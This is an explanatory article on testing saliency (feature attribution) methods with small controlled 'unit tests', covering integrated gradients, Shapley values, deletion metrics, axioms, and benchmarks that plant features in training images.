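# Unit tests for saliency methods: small controlled checks of one property of an explanation

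## What saliency methods do and why their output is hard to check

A saliency method, also called a feature attribution method, explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It scores each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, by how much that part mattered to the output. The scores for one input make up a saliency map. A map can help a doctor look for the part of a scan behind a network's diagnosis, or help an engineer find out why a model goes wrong. But maps are hard to check, because nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary trained network, and different methods often give different ones. Researchers therefore test the methods on small cases designed so that part of the correct answer is known in advance. Some researchers now call these checks unit tests, because they resemble the unit tests used in software engineering.

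### How the methods compute a map

A network that classifies photographs of animals takes in each photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), and outputs one score per class. For example, a photograph 224 pixels square might get its highest score for "wolf". A saliency method converts that score into about 50,000 scores, one per pixel, and software overlays them on the photograph as a heatmap. If the heatmap highlights the muzzle and ears, most viewers will conclude that the network recognised the wolf by its face.

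The oldest of the methods in common use comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear model, where the class score is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$ and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but in the neighbourhood of one image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

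$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The *gradient* method scores each pixel by the largest absolute value of these derivatives across its three colours. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole map. A high score means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot.

A feature's gradient measures how much the score would respond to a small change in that feature, which is not quite the same as how much the feature contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, a standard building block of networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although only $x$ could have raised the output.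 *Input times gradient* multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, $x_i \cdot \partial F/\partial x_i$, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. It also misses the contribution of $x$ here, because two times a gradient of zero is zero.

*Integrated gradients*, the remedy that Sundararajan and his co-authors propose, needs a baseline input $x'$ to stand for the absence of the features, for instance an all-black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

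$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the one-variable case with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

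*DeepLIFT*, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), also measures importance as a difference from a reference state, which the user chooses to suit the problem. It carries the differences in activation back through the network, layer by layer, in one pass, rather than averaging gradients over many points. Its scores also add up to the difference in output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule of calculus fails for such large steps. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore receive different scores because their internal structure differs.

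Raw gradient maps of photographs tend to look like speckle, and some methods are designed to clean them up. *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds a little random noise to each of many copies of the image, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R(x + \varepsilon_j)$, where $R$ is the underlying method and $\varepsilon_j$ the noise. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced *guided backpropagation*, which changes the backward pass. At every ReLU, it lets a signal through only where the unit was active in the forward pass and the signal coming back is positive. The resulting maps are cleaner, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the method can't identify features that counted against the output.

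*Grad-CAM* (2016) highlights regions of an image instead of single pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network outputs a set of coarse grids, or channels, $A_k$, each of which shows where in the image some learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* averages the gradient of the class score over all positions of a channel to get a weight $\omega_k$. The map is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \omega_k A_k)$, enlarged to the size of the photograph, and it looks like a soft blob over a region.

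The methods so far need access to the inside of the network. *LIME* needs only its outputs. It divides the image into patches, blanks out random selections of them, runs the model on each altered copy and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on copies that stay close to the original. The coefficients of that stand-in model are the scores. *Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who join a team one after another. Each player receives the change in payoff on joining, averaged over every possible order:

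$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_R \left[ v(S^R \cup i) - v(S^R) \right].$$

For a saliency map, the players are the $M$ features, $S^R$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in the order $R$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. The number of orders grows rapidly with $M$, so in practice people use approximations, the best known being SHAP.

Even complete knowledge of a function does not always determine its saliency scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller variable along the whole path. Shapley values give each variable one half, because neither raises the output alone. They call preferring one result "somewhat subjective", which is hard to dispute.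 More generally, Wang and colleagues note that there is one prediction but as many unknown scores as features, so there are infinitely many solutions. A check that required one exact map would therefore often test only whether a method follows a particular convention. It is safer to test a narrower property on which reasonable methods should agree.

### Why a convincing map proves little

A well-known classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, an observation that Wang and colleagues credit to Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME. If a saliency method highlighted the animal's face when applied to such a network, the map would be wrong. But it would match what viewers know about wolves, and they could not detect the error by looking at it.

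There is reason to expect even poor methods to produce pleasing maps. Drawing partly on randomisation checks from 2018, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that gradient-based methods tend to emphasise edges, which also draw people's eyes. A map that traces the outline of a cat's ears will look sensible whether or not the ears affected the model's output.

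In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the model actually uses. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that a plausible but unfaithful explanation is the worst kind to give a judge who relies on a model's forecast of reoffending.

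They also reject human judgement of a map as evidence of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge the map would not need it. They don't accept better user decisions as evidence either. In their invented counterexample, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that looked better, and their decisions would improve, even though every map would be false about what the model used. The argument seems right for ordinary trained models, but everything that follows depends on an exception. A person who has built the model, or has planted a feature in its training data and confirmed that the model relies on it, understands that part of the model and can say what a faithful map should show there.

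Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, since any explanation simplifies, and would rather treat it as a matter of degree. How to measure that degree remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because each way of assessing it depends on its own assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to the choice of comparison points, meaning the other inputs used to check an explanation's claim about the model. It adds that one can assess faithfulness only against a definite claim, which a heatmap alone hardly provides.

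### Truth about the model and truth about the data

If a network relies on snow to identify wolves, a saliency map that highlights the snow describes the network correctly, even though snow does not make an animal a wolf. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two notions of ground truth. The first is the features that determine the label in the process that generates the data, and the second is the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on the wrong ones. Most evaluation of saliency methods concerns the second, and "ground truth" without qualification has that meaning here.

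It is easy to confuse where an object is with what the model used to classify it. A popular check on image classifiers has people draw a box around the object and then measures how much of the saliency map falls inside. The box shows where the object is, but not whether the model used the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a butterfly for which the leaf underneath may well have contributed to the prediction.

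Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that the same Shapley formula can be used to explain either the model or the data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index, and then computed Shapley values for all five features in two ways. The interventional version of $v(S)$ breaks the statistical link between the features in $S$ and the rest, and it gives body mass index exactly zero because the model doesn't use it. The observational version keeps that link. Body mass index is correlated with waist circumference and the other features, so knowing it changes the expected output and it receives some of the credit.

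Chen and colleagues do not regard the second answer as a mistake. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model uses, because changing anything else won't change the decision. A biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a cancer drug cares little about one particular model. That model may have picked one gene out of a correlated group more or less by accident, so the biologist would rather see credit spread over the group. It is misleading to test a method against one kind of truth and report the result as if it were about the other.

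### Why deleting pixels does not settle the matter

One way to check a map without knowing the correct scores is to blank out the image's pixels in order, starting with the highest scores, and plot the model's confidence at each step. If the map is right, confidence should drop quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) calls this deletion metric the first and most widely known of its kind.

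A deleted pixel has to be replaced with something, such as black, grey or noise, and a photograph full of blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data. The network's confidence may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of clean test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on images damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most images correctly, so the original network's drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how much information the deletion removed.

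Hooker and colleagues concluded that one should always retrain the network after deleting pixels. Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the network, but, as they acknowledge, the network being evaluated is then no longer the one that the map describes. They answer that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is reasonable, but a retrained network can learn features that the original ignored, and *A matter of attitude* (2023) objects that the measure then no longer gives a good estimate of how the original behaves. It reflects the information in the data more than one model's use of it.

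Retraining can also go wrong in a less obvious way. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so deletion blanks it out. The retrained network then learns to use the position of the blank instead, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

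Choosing replacement values more carefully reduces these problems but does not remove them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared the values in current use and found none that both removed the information and kept the image similar to the training data. Deletion may still be useful as rough evidence. But when a method does badly on a deletion test, the cause may be the altered images, the model or the method, and Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical evaluation that would distinguish these causes.

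### The unit test

Programmers deal with a similar problem by writing unit tests, which run one piece of a program on a case whose answer is already known. Someone who has written a sorting function, for example, can call it on the list 3, 1, 2 and check that the result is 1, 2, 3, without trying to prove that the whole program is correct. If the test fails, she has a good idea where to look. If it passes, she knows the function works on that case, but she has learned less about whether it works on lists with a million entries.

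A unit test for a saliency method has four parts: a property, a known answer, a score and an inference. For the mortality model, the property might be that a feature with no influence on the output gets no credit. The correct credit for body mass index is known to be zero because the model has no term for it. The score could be the average size of the credit the method gives body mass index across everyone in the data. The inference needs more care. A large score means that the method does not show what this model uses, which matters to the loan applicant but not necessarily to the biologist. It does not establish how well the method works on photographs of wolves. Unlike a test of a sorting function, where the full correct output is known, this test specifies the correct value for only one of the map's five entries.

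Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) use the term "unit test" in their benchmark, *XAI-Units*, comparing each pair of a dataset and a model to a unit test that isolates one kind of behaviour. They argue that because they know how the model works, a bad result can't be blamed on a quirk of the model. Deletion can't rule out that cause. The practice is much older than the benchmark. The one-variable function of 2017 is effectively a unit test, though it wasn't called one, and in 2018 Hooker and colleagues used the phrase "a unit test for interpretability methods" to describe an earlier check of whether factors with no effect on a model's decision could change the explanation.

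## Stating one property as a condition that can fail

The rule that a saliency map should not highlight what the model ignores is too vague for an experiment to show that a method has broken it. A network might ignore a wolf's ears in one photograph and rely on them in another. A map might also give the ears a small score, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as highlighting.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a definition strict enough to test. A feature $i$ is a *dummy* if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features have:

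$$f(x_i;\, x_{N\setminus i}) = f(x_i';\, x_{N\setminus i}) \quad \text{for all } x_i,\ x_i' \text{ and } x_{N\setminus i},$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The wish then becomes a pass condition: on every test input, each dummy feature gets a score of zero. One clearly non-zero score is enough for the method to fail.

Sundararajan and Najmi made this comparison on a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. After training, seven of the ten coefficients were zero, so the model clearly ignored those features. Shapley values computed with a baseline input were zero for these features. Shapley values computed from conditional expectations, the observational version that assigned importance to body mass index in the mortality model, were non-zero for them. An auditor who relied on the conditional values could wrongly conclude that the model used a feature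 it was supposed to leave out.

### What the tester needs to know

For a zero-score condition, the tester only has to know that a feature has no influence on the output the map explains, but has to be clear about which output that is. In one of the XAI-Units models, some features add the same amount to the raw score of every class. Softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between them, so these features don't affect the probabilities. They should therefore score zero in a map of a class probability, but not in a map of a raw class score.

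Testing for an exact score requires much more, because the tester has to know the function and decide how to divide the credit among its features. Dividing the credit is easy for a linear function with a baseline of zero, because removing feature $i$ subtracts $w_i x_i$ from the output regardless of which other features are present. When features interact, reasonable definitions give different scores. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with an input of $(5,1)$ and a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi calculate that integrated gradients gives scores of 180 and 36, while Shapley values are 170 and 46. Both pairs add up to 216, the full change in the output. If a test took one pair as the ground truth, the other method would fail it.

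Both methods would pass a test that required only that $x_1$ score higher than $x_2$. For an ordering condition like this, the tester needs to know which feature matters more for the given input, but not by how much. The diabetes model has a coefficient of 399 for body mass index and 4.9 for blood pressure, so body mass index should get the larger score if a patient's two readings are equally far from the baseline. But if the patient's body mass index equals the baseline, its score should be zero, so the coefficients alone don't determine the order.

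Other conditions concern the difference between two maps. A tester who knows that two outputs depend on different parts of an image can require the map to change with the output, without knowing the right score for any pixel. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues built such a case in *Do Explanations Explain?* by optimising two patches on a random-noise image while keeping the network's weights fixed. Each patch raised the score of its own class and had little effect on the other class, so the highlights should move from one patch to the other when the explained class changes. On a scale from 0 (the highlights moved completely) to 1 (they did not move), Grad-CAM scored 0.176 and FullGrad, which combines gradients and bias terms from all layers, scored 0.931.

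A tester can require that a map stay the same without knowing what the function computes, as long as it is the same function in both cases. Sundararajan and Najmi apply this idea to Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values layer by layer. Suppose one network computes $x_1 x_2 x_3$ by multiplying the first two inputs and then multiplying the result by the third. With all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, Deep SHAP gives scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. For a network that multiplies the last two inputs first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both networks compute the same function, so at least one of the maps must be wrong as a description of it.

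Another test of this kind changes the units of a feature. Input times gradient gives a temperature of 0 °C a score of zero because it multiplies the gradient by the value. If the model receives the same temperature in Fahrenheit, as 32, and the gradient is not zero, the score is no longer zero, even though the patient and the prediction are the same.

### A conflict worked by hand

XAI-Units includes models in which one feature cancels another. Lee and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that treats a normal temperature as a good sign, unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. A version with two inputs is

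$$f(x,c) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10c),$$

where $x$ is how reassuring the temperature is and $c$ is 1 if the patient has taken the drug. For $x=3$ and $c=1$ the output is 0. It is also 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$. Without the drug it would have been 3.

Input times gradient gives $(0,0)$ because the ReLU's input is $-7$, where its slope is zero. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the ReLU's input is $-7\alpha$, which is never positive, so the gradients along the line are zero and the scores are again $(0,0)$.

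A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If $x$ is added first, the output rises from 0 to 3 and then falls back to 0 when $c$ is added, so $x$ contributes 3 and $c$ contributes $-3$. If $c$ is added first, the output stays at 0, so both contributions are 0. The Shapley values are therefore 1.5 for $x$ and $-1.5$ for $c$.

For conflicting features, Lee and colleagues define the ground truth by removing $c$ first and then $x$:

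$$\phi_c = f(3,1) - f(3,0) = -3, \qquad \phi_x = f(3,0) - f(0,0) = 3.$$

The three answers, $(0,0)$, $(1.5,-1.5)$ and $(3,-3)$, all sum to zero, which is the change in the output. Their mean squared errors against $(3,-3)$ are 9, 2.25 and 0. By this measure, integrated gradients appears to handle conflicts badly and Shapley values somewhat better.

That conclusion depends on the order of removal. For interacting features, such as a salary whose weight in a credit score depends on the client's age group, Lee and colleagues remove the features in the opposite order. But a cancellation is also an interaction, since for any $x$ between 0 and 10, the weight of $x$ in $f$ is 1 when $c=0$ and 0 when $c=1$. Under the benchmark's rule for interactions, the ground truth for this function would be $(0,0)$ and the ranking would be reversed.

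| Method or rule | Scores for $(x,c)$ | Error if the ground truth removes $c$ first | Error if it removes $x$ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | (0, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| Shapley values | (1.5, −1.5) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Remove $c$, then $x$ | (3, −3) | 0 | 9 |

There is a reasonable case for removing $c$ first. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers a unit of the same kind that estimates heart attack risk. Chest pain raises the estimate, and pain that worsens with breathing cancels the increase. Gradient-based methods give both symptoms a score of zero, which suggests that neither mattered. The problem extends beyond toy examples. The paper reports that, on average, 49% of the neurons in its multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, were involved in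 conflicts that such methods neglect. By the paper's definition, a score for $x$ smaller than 3 would underreport the conflict in the temperature example, so Shapley values would also fail.

But zero correctly describes the effect of a small change in the temperature, which would not alter the output because the patient has taken the drug. Someone who wanted to know that effect should prefer the gradient. A method can therefore fail this test because it defines importance differently, even if it computes importance correctly by its own definition.

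The scores also depend on the baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that an all-zeros baseline can produce counterintuitive scores, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. If the average patient has a temperature score of 5 and has taken no drug, we can use $(5,0)$ as the baseline, and the output then falls from 5 to 0. Removing $c$ first gives $(-2,-3)$, so the temperature's score is now negative instead of positive. Integrated gradients gives about $(-0.83,-4.17)$ and no longer misses the drug, while Shapley values are $(-1,-4)$. Their errors are 1.36 and 1, so the large gap between them has almost disappeared.

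A baseline can easily conflict with the purpose of a test, as in Lee and colleagues' own model of a zero heart rate. A heart rate of zero is important, and they write that a method should ideally give it a non-zero score. But their formula for the ground truth compares each feature with a baseline of zero. Replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing, so the formula gives the heart rate a score of zero.

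Simply replacing the fixed baseline with values from the data would not help either, because the common ways to fill in the missing features each define a different quantity. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three: drawing the features at random, drawing them conditionally on other features, and following the causal structure of the data.

### Conditions that depend on fewer choices

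Weaker conditions often hold under all the competing definitions, whereas a test of exact scores may only check whether a method shares the tester's conventions. Suppose the temperature model also received the patient's room number and ignored it. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, baseline Shapley values and both removal orders would all give the room number a score of zero, with either baseline. In all the calculations above, $x$ also scores at least as high as $c$. If a method broke either condition, the choice among these definitions would not explain the failure.

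A weak condition is also easier to pass by accident. A method that always returned a map of zeros would pass both of these tests, so the tester needs another case in which some feature must get a non-zero score. We can get one from the temperature model by changing the baseline to $(3,0)$, the same patient without the drug. Only $c$ now differs between the baseline and the input, so there is no removal order to choose. The output falls from 3 to 0, so $c$ should get $-3$. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give $-3$, while input times gradient still gives zero. This failure is much fairer than the earlier one, because the test is explicitly about the difference the drug made, and we chose the baseline to measure that difference.

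### Axioms as a source of tests

The comparison with and without the drug tests a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Sensitivity is an axiom, a property that a method's designers stipulate in advance and then try to prove the method has. Two other axioms are completeness and symmetry. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that the function treats interchangeably and that have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Deep SHAP violates symmetry when it assigns scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 to a product of three inputs that all equal 1.

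If enough axioms are imposed, only one method may satisfy them all. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes this as a way to characterise a method, but which method remains depends on the axioms chosen. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values both satisfy completeness, symmetry and the dummy condition. Sundararajan and Najmi single out integrated gradients by adding proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. This is why the scores for $(5+1)^3$ were in the ratio 5 to 1. They single out baseline Shapley values by requiring instead that raising a feature never lowers its score if the function never decreases in that feature. Both requirements seem sensible, and it is hard to see what experiment could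 decide between them.

A proved property is still worth testing, because software may depart from the mathematics. Khakzar and colleagues make this argument and test the dummy condition on an image network by optimising a patch so that adding or removing it has almost no effect on a class. Integrated gradients provably satisfies the dummy axiom but scored 0.534, where 0 is best. This does not necessarily contradict the proof, because the optimisation constrained the patch's effect only when it was fully present or fully absent, and even then removing patches in these set-ups changed the output by about 7% on average. Integrated gradients also uses intermediate images, in which the patch is partly faded and may well affect the class. A true dummy has no effect at any value, so the experiment tested a somewhat different property from the one in the proof.

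Satisfying axioms does not make a method useful either. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, note that a map with the same score for every pixel can satisfy completeness, vary continuously with the input and be identical for all networks that compute the same function. Such a map would be useless, but it would also fail the dummy condition, so one could argue for adding more axioms.

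In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. The linearity condition requires that, when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. They prove that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether increasing a feature would increase the output.

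An example with one feature shows part of the reason. Let $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - x^2$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Both functions go from 0 to 2, so any complete method must give $x$ a score of 2 for both. But at $x = 2$, a small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Completeness ties the score to the function's total change from the baseline to the input, which may not show how the function behaves near the input.

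The dummy condition requires only that an unused feature get zero, so a method that passes can also give zero to a feature the model uses. In the temperature model, integrated gradients gives the drug zero even though the model uses it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on clinical trials in which the researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. Passing the dummy test would not justify that conclusion.

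### One property at a time

Suppose a model contains an unused feature, a conflict and a sudden jump, and a method's average error on it is 4. Any of the three could have caused the error. If each is tested separately and the method fails only the conflict test, the tester can look for the cause in a flat ReLU, as in the calculation above.

It also helps to test a property narrower than "faithfulness". In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) reviewed mathematical definitions of the properties of explanations and found that the same name was used for different quantities, and different names for the same quantity. One published measure of faithfulness is a form of the deletion metric, while another changes one pixel at a time and correlates the saliency scores with the changes in output. Tomsett and colleagues compared these measures on a small image classifier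 and concluded that they did not measure the same property. If a method does well on one and badly on the other, knowing that both are called "faithfulness" doesn't help explain why.

The results of separate tests still need to be read together. Khakzar and colleagues checked whether nine methods shared the credit between two interchangeable patches. Guided backpropagation did best, but it also gave a lot of credit to a patch with almost no effect. They suggest that such a method may be highlighting everything, in which case its success at sharing credit means little.

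The main drawback of this approach is that some properties conflict, so it may be impossible for any method to pass every test. Lee and colleagues give the example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-100)$, whose gradient jumps from 0 to 1 when $x$ goes from 99.9 to 100.1. A test of whether the map reports the local slope correctly requires that jump, while a test of whether similar inputs get similar maps penalises it. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero moves only from 0 to 0.1, so it does well on the second test but fails the first, because its score is not the slope.

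Correlated features create a conflict between faithfulness and stability. If two features carry nearly the same information, two equally accurate models may each rely more on a different one. A faithful ranking must then change from one model to the other, which a stable ranking can't do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under these conditions. "Complete" must mean here that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that the scores add up. A method could avoid the conflict by ranking the two features as tied, but it would then fail any test that required it to choose between them.

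Which failures are acceptable depends on what the map is for. Subhash and colleagues contrast a patient who wants to know what to change to reduce a cardiac risk with a scientist looking for unknown protein interactions. False positives are a serious problem for the patient, who may act on them to no effect. The scientist can use domain knowledge to rule them out, and would be worse off with a map that missed a real interaction.

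## Training models on data built to control what they rely on

Sundararajan and Najmi could tell which features their diabetes model ignored because the coefficients were zero. The weights of a deep image network are much harder to interpret, but an experimenter can control its training data. The network will probably learn to use a planted feature if it predicts the label, whereas a feature that appears equally often with every label doesn't help the network predict it. The experimenter can then compare saliency maps with what the network should have learned from the data, provided that the network did learn it.

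### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used this approach to test for false positives, meaning high scores for features that matter little to the network. Their benchmark, BAM, requires only that a feature score lower where it matters less. It doesn't require a score of zero for an unimportant feature, because nobody knows exactly how important a feature is to a trained network.

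Yang and Kim cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs, birds and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, corn fields and bamboo forests. They left out scenes that already contained one of the objects. There are 1,000 images for each pairing of object and scene, or 100,000 in all. Every image has two correct labels, such as "dog" and "bamboo forest", so they could use the same images to train one network on the object labels and another on the scene labels.

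Dogs are equally common in all ten scenes, so a dog should be of no use to the scene network. To check this, Yang and Kim tested both networks on images with either the scene or the object removed:

| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

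With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. Each network therefore depends on the part of the image that it learned to label. The scene network did slightly better without the objects, presumably because the objects hid some of the scenery.

For a finer comparison, Yang and Kim trained ten more scene networks and varied how many of the ten scene classes contained a dog, always including bamboo forests. The dog is an excellent clue to a bamboo forest if no other class has one, and useless if every class does. Removing the dog from the bamboo forests reduced accuracy from 97% to 78% when only that class had dogs, and from 95% to 93% when all ten did. Across the ten networks, the drop is 14 to 21 percentage points when at most six classes have dogs, and never more than 2 points when more do. This looks more like a single step than the general decline Yang and Kim describe. It is good evidence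 that the dog matters more to the first six networks than to the last four, but it doesn't establish an order within either group.

### Three scores for false positives

To score a map, Yang and Kim rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and take the average over the pixels of the object. It would be simple to require a low average for the scene network, but a map of zeros would then be perfect, and methods that use different scales would not be comparable. The *model contrast score* avoids the first problem by comparing two networks:

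$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_o) - G(f_s),$$

where $G$ is the object's average score over all correctly classified images, $f_o$ is the object network and $f_s$ is the scene network. A good method should give a large difference, and a map of zeros gives none.

Most people who use a saliency method have only one network to explain, so the *input dependence rate* uses only the scene network. It is the percentage of images in which the pasted object scores lower than the scenery it covers. Yang and Kim measure the scenery's score on the same image without the object. The remaining images are false positives, because the map gives more credit to the less useful pixels. A region chosen at random gives a rate of about 50%.

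Both of these scores need a specially made dataset. The *input independence rate* works for any network whose gradients are available. Starting from the pixels of a dog, an optimiser looks for a patch $\delta$ that hardly changes the network's raw class scores $f$:

$$\min_\delta \; \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 - \eta\,\|\delta\|_2 + R.$$

The second term keeps the patch from shrinking to nothing, and $R$ keeps it looking natural. In one example, the class scores changed by 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9, and the patch still looked like a dog. The rate is the percentage of images in which adding the patch changes the region's average saliency score by less than 10%. Yang and Kim chose that threshold because it was the point at which they could clearly see a difference.

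However, the network may rely on the patch when its output is unchanged, because effects can cancel out, as they did in the temperature model. For example, a dog-like patch could hide some evidence of bamboo and replace it with evidence of its own. A low input independence rate is therefore weaker evidence of false positives than a low input dependence rate.

Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. Only TCAV had a higher model contrast score, and the other two scores don't apply to TCAV because it rates a concept such as "dog" for the whole network instead of scoring pixels. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did best on the two input-based scores, but the gradient had a low model contrast score. Guided backpropagation drew the edges of the dog in much the same way for every network. On the input independence rate, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient rated the useless patch as much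 more important than the original pixels in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim suspect this is partly because some methods, such as input times gradient and integrated gradients, multiply by the input, which lets a highly visible patch affect the map directly.

The gradient could do so well on one comparison and so badly on another because the input dependence rate counts only the direction of a difference, not its size. Suppose that in every image a pasted dog scores 0.10 in the scene network, the scenery behind it scores 0.11, and the same dog scores 0.12 in the object network. The input dependence rate is then 100%, but the model contrast score is only 0.02, and someone looking at the two maps would struggle to tell which network was detecting dogs.

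### Making the planted feature necessary

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) object that a scene network trained on bamboo forests with dogs can still recognise the bamboo, so it might rely on the scenery alone. A saliency map that ignored the dog would then be correct. Yang and Kim's removal check addresses much of this objection, but only after training. Zhou and colleagues instead make the other clues unreliable before training, so that a network can't reach high accuracy without the planted feature. They call the resulting tests "unit tests".

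Take photographs of two similar birds, the common tern and Forster's tern. Each photograph keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the label of the other species. A network that looks only at the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

If $r = 0.8$, about 800 of 1,000 photographs keep their labels, so a perfect bird classifier gets about 800 right. If $r = 0.3$, it does best by always naming the wrong species, which gets about 700 right. If $r = 0.5$, the birds don't help predict the labels. Zhou and colleagues then alter the images according to the new labels, for example by putting a watermark on every image now labelled "common tern". A network that detects the watermark can reach 100%, and any network that reliably exceeds $p^*$ must be using it.

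On a small test set a network could exceed the limit by luck. The probability that it reaches an accuracy of $p$ on $N$ images without the planted feature is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, the chance of getting at least 15 of 20 images right is about 2%. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images for each pair of species, and the chance of getting at least 190 of those right is about $10^{-44}$.

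How much a high accuracy proves about the network's use of the watermark depends on $r$. With $r = 0.8$, an accuracy of 85% shows that the network uses the watermark to some extent, but it may still get most of its answers from the birds. With $r = 0.5$ and an accuracy near 100%, nearly all of the network's success comes from the watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore require nearly all of the map's total score to fall on the altered region.

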